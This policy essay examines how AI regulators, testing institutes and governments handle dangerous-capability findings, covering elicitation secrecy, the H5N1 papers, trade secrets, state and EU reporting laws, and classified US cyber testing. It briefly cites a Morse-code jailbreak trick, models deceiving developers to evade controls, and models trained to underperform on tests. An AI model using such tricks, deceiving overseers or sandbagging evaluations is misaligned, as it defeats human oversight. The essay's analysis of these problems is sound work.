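Some elicitation methods greatly improve a model's results. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed post-training enhancements such as better prompts, tools and scaffolding, and expressed each gain as the extra training computation needed to produce the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in computation, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

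Those estimates are out of date. Current models often use tools and reason at length by default, so adding either would probably help them less than it helped 2023 models.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example from cybersecurity. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand improved performance on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark by up to 20 times, with techniques including tools and step-by-step reasoning. A score can't exceed 100%, so a twentyfold gain means the model started at 5% or lower.

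A gain that large can make a method sensitive, because someone who already had access to the model could have used those techniques to get much more out of it without training anything. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) describes the dilemma for government testing institutes: if they share detailed methods, more institutes can run the tests, but a leak could help malicious actors elicit the same capabilities.

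### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, the US government faced a similar problem with two papers about bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, based in Wisconsin, altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

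The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only advise, to review the papers before publication. In December 2011, all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The members explained their reasoning in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Before these experiments, nobody had known whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and governments needed to know so that they could prepare.

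In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. It thought the warning was worth the risk of telling a would-be attacker that such a virus was possible.

The plan to withhold the details depended on still getting them to the scientists who needed them. The government said it was working on a secure system, and *Science* agreed to the cuts on condition that there be a written plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January, 39 flu researchers began a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow time for discussion, but it lasted about a year.

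The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts and officials to Geneva in February 2012, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They had to consider who would qualify for access, who would decide, and how to keep the details confidential once laboratories in many countries had them. They concluded that no practical system for this existed and that nobody could set one up quickly. They also doubted that redaction would achieve much. The researchers had used familiar methods, so knowledgeable scientists could have worked out what was missing.

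The group favoured full publication after a delay. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), the two dissenters were Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute that funded the studies.

In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its advice. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after clarifications. The majority judged that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought the data could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation.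 The six dissenters interpreted Fouchier's data differently and thought his paper would directly enable misuse. They added that focusing too much on these laboratory mutations might distract health officials from more important ones in nature.

The official reasons may not fully explain the board's vote. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had failed because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. Another member, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

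The journals published the studies in May and June, but the board had still advised that Fouchier's paper leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. It also urged the government to create a secure way to share sensitive results, because it expected more such cases soon.

Sharing an AI finding would be easier for a regulator in one respect, because it would need to reach only a small number of frontier developers and testing institutes, whereas flu researchers and health officials work all over the world. But export controls, at least, are still an obstacle. In 2012, CIDRAP News listed US and Dutch export rules among the obstacles to limited sharing of the flu research. Hersman (2026) warns in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that an AI company could face civil or criminal penalties for passing on findings that fall under export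 controls, so it is safer for the company to stay silent. Hersman, who once directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, adds that companies and the government have no established system for sharing information about biological risks from AI.

### Whether to withhold the method

The main argument for withholding a method is that nobody can take it back after publication. If the method works on a closed model, the developer can at least try to block it for every user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open-weight developers can't do this, because they can't make people install an update. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so a method published for a closed model today may soon work on open-weight copies that the developer can't update.

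Defenders, such as developers and institutes that test other models, often need the elicitation method, but that is a reason to share it with them, not with everyone. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) makes a broader case for openness about how software products might be attacked, partly because outsiders may notice a threat that the maker missed. Under its proposal, companies would first remove unsuitable material and could mention a new protection without giving the details. Its argument supports publishing a threat more than publishing instructions for carrying it out.

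Secrecy also decays, so withholding a method only delays its spread. The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. In a sample of 1,417 security advisories that Lbath and colleagues examined, the median time between a flaw's report and its fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A delay of four to eight months would therefore give many software makers time to release a fix. It would often be too short to protect their customers, since large organisations can take more than six months to install a patch on 90% of their machines. Volunteers and other outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Biological weapons have no equivalent of a quick patch, so a few months might achieve less, although a developer could use them to strengthen its own safeguards.

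Rivals may also find the method independently. The two flu teams made the virus transmissible by different experimental routes and with different sets of mutations, which suggests that hiding one route would not have stopped people from finding others. But rediscovery can be slow. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year, though AI has since made searching for them much easier. An elicitation method that combines standard techniques probably won't stay secret for long, but an unusual one, such as asking in Morse code, might.

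A regulator should be careful about taking a developer's word that a method is too dangerous to share. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and a company that would lose its lead by revealing a method has an obvious reason to call it hazardous. The company may still be right, so the regulator can ask whether it is mainly worried about criminals or competitors, and what either group could do with the method that it can't already do.

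*Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes a similar check for decisions about releasing models. Before claiming that a restriction gains time, a reviewer should name the groups it would affect, list the substitutes each could get, and say what protection defenders could put in place and when. By that standard, there is a strong case for withholding an unusual method that makes an open-weight model useful for building a biological weapon, even if the secret would last only a few months, but withholding a standard prompting technique that any competent tester would try in the first week would achieve little.

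## Trade secrets in reports to regulators

A developer may accept that a regulator needs its elicitation method but still object that the method is a trade secret. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, set out EU law's three conditions for a trade secret: the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law has much the same conditions and excludes anything that others could readily work out by proper means. Under both systems, a rival that independently makes the same discovery may use it.

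### Which parts of a finding qualify

Of the information in these reports, test scores have the weakest claim to trade secret protection. Once a developer publishes a score in a system card, it is no longer secret. An unpublished score has some commercial value because it would show rivals how far the developer has got. But a company that hides an alarming score may be more worried about its customers and the government than about its rivals, and trade secret law is poorly suited to protecting a reputation.

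A private test set is more likely to qualify as a trade secret. Specialists take time to write the questions, and the questions lose much of their value if they leak into training data, because a model can then score well from memory. If the developer licensed the test set, the secret may belong to the licensor, and the developer may not be free to hand it over.

Only some elicitation methods can be trade secrets. Everybody in the field knows that a model does better with web search and more time to reason, so a developer can't claim that knowledge as a trade secret. A particular combination of fine-tuning data, tools and prompts can qualify even if each part is well known. The developer must also have taken steps to keep the combination secret, which would be hard to show if it had let outside testers use the method without a confidentiality agreement.

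Training techniques usually have the strongest claim to trade secret protection. Margoni and King argue that the legal conditions generally fit bounded know-how better than large collections of material from public sources. A method for filtering and mixing web pages could therefore qualify even though the pages don't.

Trade secrets and information hazards are different problems. A simple trick like asking for bomb instructions in Morse code would be dangerous to publish if it still worked, but it has almost no commercial value. A regulator that receives a report marked "confidential" needs to know whether the developer wants to protect a trade secret or prevent misuse, because the precautions differ.

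### Publishing a secret, passing it on and using it

Suppose developer A tells a regulator that its model can break into well-defended networks when given a particular set of tools. The regulator could publish A's account, which would permanently destroy the trade secret. It could instead pass the account to developer B in confidence. The account might still legally be a trade secret, since the public wouldn't have it, but A would have lost its advantage over a direct competitor. Or the regulator could use the account to regulate B without revealing it, either by running A's test on B's model or by ordering B to test for the capability using its own methods.

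People often treat these three acts as one, and a developer that objects to "disclosure" may have a strong case against the first two but a weak one against the third. Using a secret can still reveal part of it, though. If the regulator orders B to test for one unusual ability, B has reason to think somebody has found it, and there are so few frontier developers that B may guess who. If the regulator runs A's test on B's own computers, B may be able to read the prompts and tools in its logs.

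### What US federal officials may reveal

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a rival of the company that supplied them, can request a federal agency's records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information it obtained from outside the federal government. For decades, courts treated commercial or financial information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

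The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery shop received in food stamps, and a grocers' trade association fought the release. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show "Substantial Competitive Harm"* (2019) explains that owners no longer have to prove such harm.

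An unpublished score that a developer reports to an agency can be exempt from disclosure even if it isn't a trade secret, as long as it counts as commercial information, the developer has kept it private and the agency has promised to do the same. Protection is less certain when a government tester produces the score, because the agency hasn't obtained it from anyone. But the score might still reveal information the developer supplied.

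The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the ruling may make some companies more willing to give information to the government. An appeals court had already given voluntary reports extra protection in *Critical Mass* (1992), a case about nuclear plants.

Exemption 4 allows but doesn't require an agency to withhold information. The requirement comes from the Trade Secrets Act, under which a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets or certain other business information without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act has no general exception for a recipient who promises secrecy, so an official who wanted to send A's method to B would need authority from a statute, or from a regulation based on one. Because the Act punishes disclosure, it doesn't prevent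 an official from reading A's report and deciding to test B's model, provided that the order to B doesn't contain A's secret.

### When using a secret can be a taking

The US Constitution may restrict a regulator's use of trade secrets as well as their disclosure. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and the leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984). To register a pesticide, companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data. The EPA could then use the data to judge a competitor's later application, and could publish some of it. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, sued. The trial court ruled that the provisions were unconstitutional and barred the EPA from enforcing them.

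The US Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property under the Fifth Amendment. It held that the government could take that property either by disclosing the data or by letting others benefit from it. Whether it had done so depended on what the law promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
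- Between October 1972 and September 1978, a company could mark data as a trade secret. The EPA could not then reveal the data, or use it for another applicant without permission. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- From October 1978, companies knew that the EPA could use and publish the data under new rules. A company that still chose to apply had accepted those terms.

O'Connor, dissenting in part, thought that publishing the oldest data would be a taking. She wanted the trial court to find more facts before anyone decided whether using it inside the agency for other applicants was also a taking.

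The majority also distinguished the loss of a secret from bad news about a product. If a pesticide's sales fall because the public learns that it has harmful side effects, the government hasn't taken a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a regulator would probably take nothing that A owned if it announced that A's model could help a beginner build a weapon but didn't explain how A had shown it.

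For AI findings, the timing of the promise matters most. Congress could pass a reporting law that let the regulator use each finding when regulating other developers, and companies would then report on those terms. An agency that promised to use a method only to assess A's model, and later used it to help B, would be in a worse legal position. Even then, the Court in Monsanto would not block the EPA's programme when the company could sue for compensation. A regulator with legal authority to share a method in an emergency could therefore share it before any compensation claim was resolved.

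Courts might not treat an AI reporting law like the later pesticide rules. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government cited *Monsanto* to defend a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The Court replied that Monsanto had received a licence to sell dangerous chemicals in exchange for its data, whereas selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government. An AI developer would no doubt argue that selling its model is not a special benefit either, though that argument would be weakest for a model that had just crossed a weapons threshold.

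### Paying to rely on a rival's data

The pesticide law addressed the dispute by making the later company pay. Since 1978, the developer of a new active ingredient has had exclusive use of its data for ten years, during which the EPA can't use the data to support a competitor's application without the developer's permission. A later applicant that relies on other data within 15 years of its submission must offer compensation, and an arbitrator decides the amount if the companies can't agree. The applicant doesn't need to see the studies because the EPA already has them. In the government's brief, Solicitor General Lee (1984) pointed out that the law still protected formulas and manufacturing processes as trade secrets.

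A similar rule for AI would keep the training recipe out of the exchange and let a regulator use A's evidence without showing it to B. But the pesticide system works because the later company wants the data, which saves it the cost of repeating the studies and gets its product approved. A dangerous-capability finding is more likely to bring B a compulsory test or a delayed release, so B has no reason to pay for it. A has little need for compensation, since it would benefit if the regulator restricted B.

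A study of a chemical's toxicity is useful evidence about the same chemical from another manufacturer, but one AI developer's finding may not hold for another's model. Ten years of exclusive use would also be far too long in an industry where a lead can last only months.

A less famous part of the pesticide law fits better. When the EPA decides it needs more data about a pesticide already on sale, it notifies every company with a registration for that pesticide. The companies can produce the data jointly and share the cost, with arbitration if they disagree, and the EPA can suspend the product of a company that doesn't take part. An AI regulator could respond to A's finding similarly, by requiring A, B, C and D to pay for a common test of all their models. If the test used A's private questions or method, the others would owe A a share of the development cost, which would give A some reason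 to build good tests. The payment would not compensate A for the advantage it lost if B learned the method, so an outside tester would still have to hold the method.

### What the AI laws require developers to report

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that cover frontier developers. California's is *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), or SB 53. New York's is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The EU's is the AI Act, and developers can meet their safety duties under it by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025).

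| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rules apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Where a test finding would appear | Public summary at release; confidential summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months | The same | Report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market |
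| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Main protection | Exemption from public-records requests | Exemption from public-records requests | Duty of confidentiality under Article 78 |
| Whom the recipient may tell | State bodies and the federal government | Other government bodies | Other authorities; warnings also possible |

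The short deadlines in the state laws don't apply to most dangerous-capability findings. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke deception. A developer whose tests show that its model could help make a biological weapon therefore has no incident to report.

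It would have to mention the result elsewhere. Before or at release, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, so a finding about an unreleased model might reach the state. But a summary can easily omit the elicitation method. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, regardless of capability.

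A developer may redact trade secrets from the published documents, along with details whose release would endanger public safety, security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Whether a state may tell other developers

Neither state law expressly allows the recipient to send a report to another developer. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so. The provision allowing this doesn't mention the confidential summaries of internal-use risks, which are the documents most likely to contain an early finding. The office must restrict access to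 those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

New York's new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, will have more freedom. It can send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it "may consider" trade secrets when doing so but doesn't have to. It can also consider the need to coordinate with agencies "or other entities", which could include companies, though this power only lets it share with government bodies.

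Other developers will have only annual reports. California's first is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Both will give anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and must not compromise a developer's trade secrets. New York's office can add anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could include a general warning about a capability, but a yearly report is a slow way to deliver one.

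The state rules may not last in their present form. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*), but members of Congress have drafted bills that would override such laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. In September, Stan reported on a Senate draft that would also let the federal government block unsafe models (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, though a federal standard could follow (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

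### What the EU's AI Office may do with a finding

The EU's AI Office is likely to learn more about a finding than either state. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that has signed the Code must send the Office a report on each model's systemic risks, including how it analysed and reduced them, before putting the model on the market. The Code also requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matched to what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). After a serious incident, the developer must report the chain of events and provide a root-cause analysis, according to the Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Office can also ask any provider of a general-purpose model for technical documentation,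 including those that haven't signed.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

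The article does not affect authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore probably warn B that frontier models had gained a dangerous ability. Sending B the method would be much harder to justify, because a warning rarely needs to include it and the duty to protect trade secrets would still apply.

The Office could use A's method itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the enforcement actions available from August 2026. An official who had read A's report could ask for access to B's model and run the same test. The deletion rule might prevent this. If the Office obtained the method only to assess A's model, A could argue that the Office had to delete it once that assessment was over. The Office would have a stronger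 case for keeping the method if it stated at the start that it would also use the information to assess the same risk in other models.

### Whether companies claim too much secrecy

Companies have an incentive to call everything a trade secret, and Gauci (2025) argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the AI Act makes this easy. Regulators must justify their requests, but a company can often delay them just by claiming confidentiality, and the Act has no built-in procedure for settling the dispute. Gauci also argues that debates about secrecy confuse public disclosure with confidential disclosure to an authority, though only public disclosure exposes the secret to everyone.

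Margoni and King argue that a company can't decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding information. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a person who wanted to know how an automated credit assessment had worked. The company could not refuse simply by invoking trade secrecy. It had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests in that case. Margoni and King would apply the same procedure to the AI Act. The developer would have to substantiate its claim, and an authority would decide and record its reasons.

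The answer is a persuasive way to run the system, but it is not yet settled law for AI findings. The judgment concerned an individual's right of access under data-protection law, not a regulator's request for A's method in order to test B's model. The regulator's case is easier in one respect, since Article 78 is already written on the assumption that authorities will hold trade secrets, and A would have to explain why a confidential reader was a threat. A could still point to the "strictly necessary" limit and argue that the regulator can test B's model without A's method.

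Speed is a more practical difficulty. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate a trade-secret claim. The regulator would then see the material in a secure setting. That would be much better than indefinite delay, but too slow if B plans to release its model next week. A regulator could avoid some of the dispute by asking for the score and the test conditions first. A's claim to secrecy over those is weak, and they may be enough to justify ordering B to run a test.

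## When a government classifies a finding

A developer may withhold part of a finding to protect trade secrets, but a government can also classify a finding for its own reasons. The developer may then be among those who can't learn what officials know. This became a practical problem in the United States in June 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to test AI models' hacking ability against a classified standard.

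An authorised official classifies information by deciding that its disclosure could damage national security. Officials may then show it only to people who hold a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work.

### Whether classification can reach a company's test result

Most US classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009 and which FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* describes as the governing order. An official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

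1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into a listed category, such as scientific matters relating to national security.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

Officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs protection, and they may not do so to restrain competition.

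The second condition prevents the government from classifying most private findings. An earlier order, issued by the Clinton White House in 1995, defined "control" narrowly, as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. President Carter's 1978 order more explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless the research drew on classified information or the government had acquired a proprietary interest. Obama's order does not repeat that sentence, but it keeps the ownership condition.

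Applied to AI tests, the condition probably gives these results:

| How the result came about | Whether an official could classify it |
| --- | --- |
| Developer A runs its own test on its own model | No |
| A sends that result to an agency | The agency could classify its own analysis, but A could still publish the original result |
| A runs a test under a government contract, or with classified questions | Yes, at least in part |
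| A government agency tests A's model | Yes |

The same capability can therefore be secret in a government file and public in A's system card. A confidentiality agreement with the government may restrict A even where classification does not.

### Restricted Data, patents and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets a separate rule for nuclear weapons. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified. Data can meet this definition even if the government never owned or produced it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. If A's testers got a model to produce a workable bomb design, the transcript could be Restricted Data as soon as the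 model wrote it. No equivalent statute covers biological weapons or hacking.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can also order a private applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The applicant gets no patent while the order lasts, but can claim compensation. Such orders would rarely cover an elicitation method, because a developer that wants to protect one as a trade secret has no reason to apply for a patent.

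The hardest test of the nuclear rule was *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government sued to stop publication, saying the article contained Restricted Data.

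Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that much of it came from public material, but he found that some of its key concepts were not public and might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He thought that wrongly restricting the press would be serious, but that wrongly allowing publication would be worse because it might lead to nuclear war. He also saw two differences from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those documents were historical, and Congress had not authorised an injunction against publishing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did authorise one against the magazine.

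Six months later, in September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that disclosed much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* then published the article. No appeals court decided whether the government can stop someone from publishing Restricted Data that they derived without access to government secrets.

A government that wanted to stop A from publishing a finding about hacking or biology would be in a weaker position than it was in 1979, because it would have no statute comparable to the one it had then. It might use export controls, but those mainly restrict transfers to foreigners.

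### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) avoids the ownership problem for its own tests because the government does the testing. It gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

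The three departments also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see the assessment of its own model.

The rest of the scheme for developers is voluntary. A company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The company can also help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public one. The government's access is subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections,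 but the order does not specify their details.

An earlier draft proposed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that disputes its designation would have to challenge it under some other law. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute noted on X that a company that declines to join the programme can still be designated.

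The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, a body that receives reports, sorts them and passes each to those who can act on it. It coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real, and sets priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. A bank could learn from it that a program needs an urgent update. Developer B would not learn that A's model had found the flaw, or how A's testers got the model to find it.

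### How the government has carried it out

The White House (2026) named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle and said it had begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the launch to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the clearinghouse's success will depend on whether companies trust it enough to report what they find. The law firm Ropes & Gray cautions that a litigant might later subpoena the vulnerability data a company has shared.

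The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, and officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. The administration did not publish the framework, although the order classifies the benchmarking process, not the framework itself. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

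The public knows about the framework mainly through people briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, the review would also restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many other regulatory proposals overlook.

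Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational or that any developer had supplied a model through it.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because the UK AISI depends on access to American companies' models. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised independent audits and stronger internal controls in a separate accord that did not replace the classified test (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'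 safety commitments*, 30 September).

### A developer that cannot see the standard

Suppose the NSA tests developer A's model and tells A only that the model is covered. The developer doesn't know whether the model found an unknown flaw, broke into a defended network or evaded detection, so the developer can't tell which safeguard to strengthen. It could run its own tests but wouldn't know whether they measured the ability that worried the NSA.

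A verdict of "not covered" is no easier to interpret, since the NSA's testers may have failed to elicit the ability. A developer often knows better than an outsider which tools get the most out of its model, and could point out a mistake if it saw the test conditions. Under a classified process, A may release the model based on a negative result that no one outside government, including A, can check.

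The reported definition creates another problem for extending findings. "State of the art" normally means among the best at the time, so the bar rises as models improve, but a capability does not stop being dangerous when a better model comes out. Suppose the NSA designates A's model in August because it can break into a certain kind of network. In December, B releases a model with the same ability, but by then A and C have stronger ones. On a literal reading, B's model is not state of the art and falls outside the framework, even though criminals could use it to do everything that caused concern in August. The framework does not define the term, so officials may read it differently, but B has no way to know which reading they use.

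The framework also reportedly excludes open-weight models, even those from Chinese companies close to the American frontier. The NSA could still benchmark such a model once it was public, but it would have no arrangement for testing it before release.

### What a rival's staff may hear

If the government classifies the finding about A's model, an official who wants to warn B has to find someone at B with a clearance. B also normally needs a facility clearance before it can keep classified documents on its premises, and the government examines foreign ownership before granting one. Foreign citizens are ineligible for a US security clearance, with limited exceptions, and frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a company based in France or China would have even less chance of a full briefing.

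In June, Anthropic disabled its models for everyone, although the export-control directive covered only foreign nationals. B might find it similarly hard to separate people by nationality if it had to keep a finding from some members of the team that tests its models.

One remedy is to give a few of B's staff security clearances. The US government already does this for some employees of banks, utilities and other infrastructure companies so that they can receive threat briefings. About six Anthropic engineers were also working inside the NSA in June to help the agency use Mythos, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of a *Financial Times* report (2026).

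A cleared employee who learns of the finding can't tell uncleared colleagues, who would probably be the ones running the test. Even asking them to run it may reveal what she heard. She also has to be careful when colleagues discover the same thing on their own, because information isn't declassified just by appearing elsewhere. B might therefore prefer to keep its best engineers out of the briefing.

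The other remedy is an unclassified summary. Intelligence agencies sometimes write a report with a "tearline", below which the text is safe for a wider audience. For B, that text might read: "Before release, test whether your model can break into a defended network when it has several days and its own tools." The whole testing team, including its foreign members, could read it. It would be enough to prompt a test, but B would have to devise the method.

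The two remedies work better together. A cleared employee could compare B's test plan with the classified account and tell the government if the plan lacked something essential. The government could then decide whether to disclose one more detail. This would take time, though, and B might have only weeks before release.

### Whether to publish the criteria

The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The tasks may also reveal weaknesses in government networks or techniques the NSA uses itself. And like any private test set, they lose their value if they leak into training data. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government treats companies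 consistently, as the same article notes.

The argument is weaker for the threshold. The government could describe it in words, for example as the ability to break into a defended corporate network without human help, and keep the network and the exact score secret. A developer might train its model to stop just short of the threshold. That would be a good outcome if the model really were less capable. If the developer had only taught it to do badly on tests, officials would need better ways to draw out its full abilities, whether or not the threshold was public.

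Withholding the framework, which the order never classified, is hardest to defend. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump in September to ask for its release. They conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that rules known only to the largest AI companies could entrench those companies. Firms that officials haven't briefed may also not volunteer because they know too little about the scheme, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

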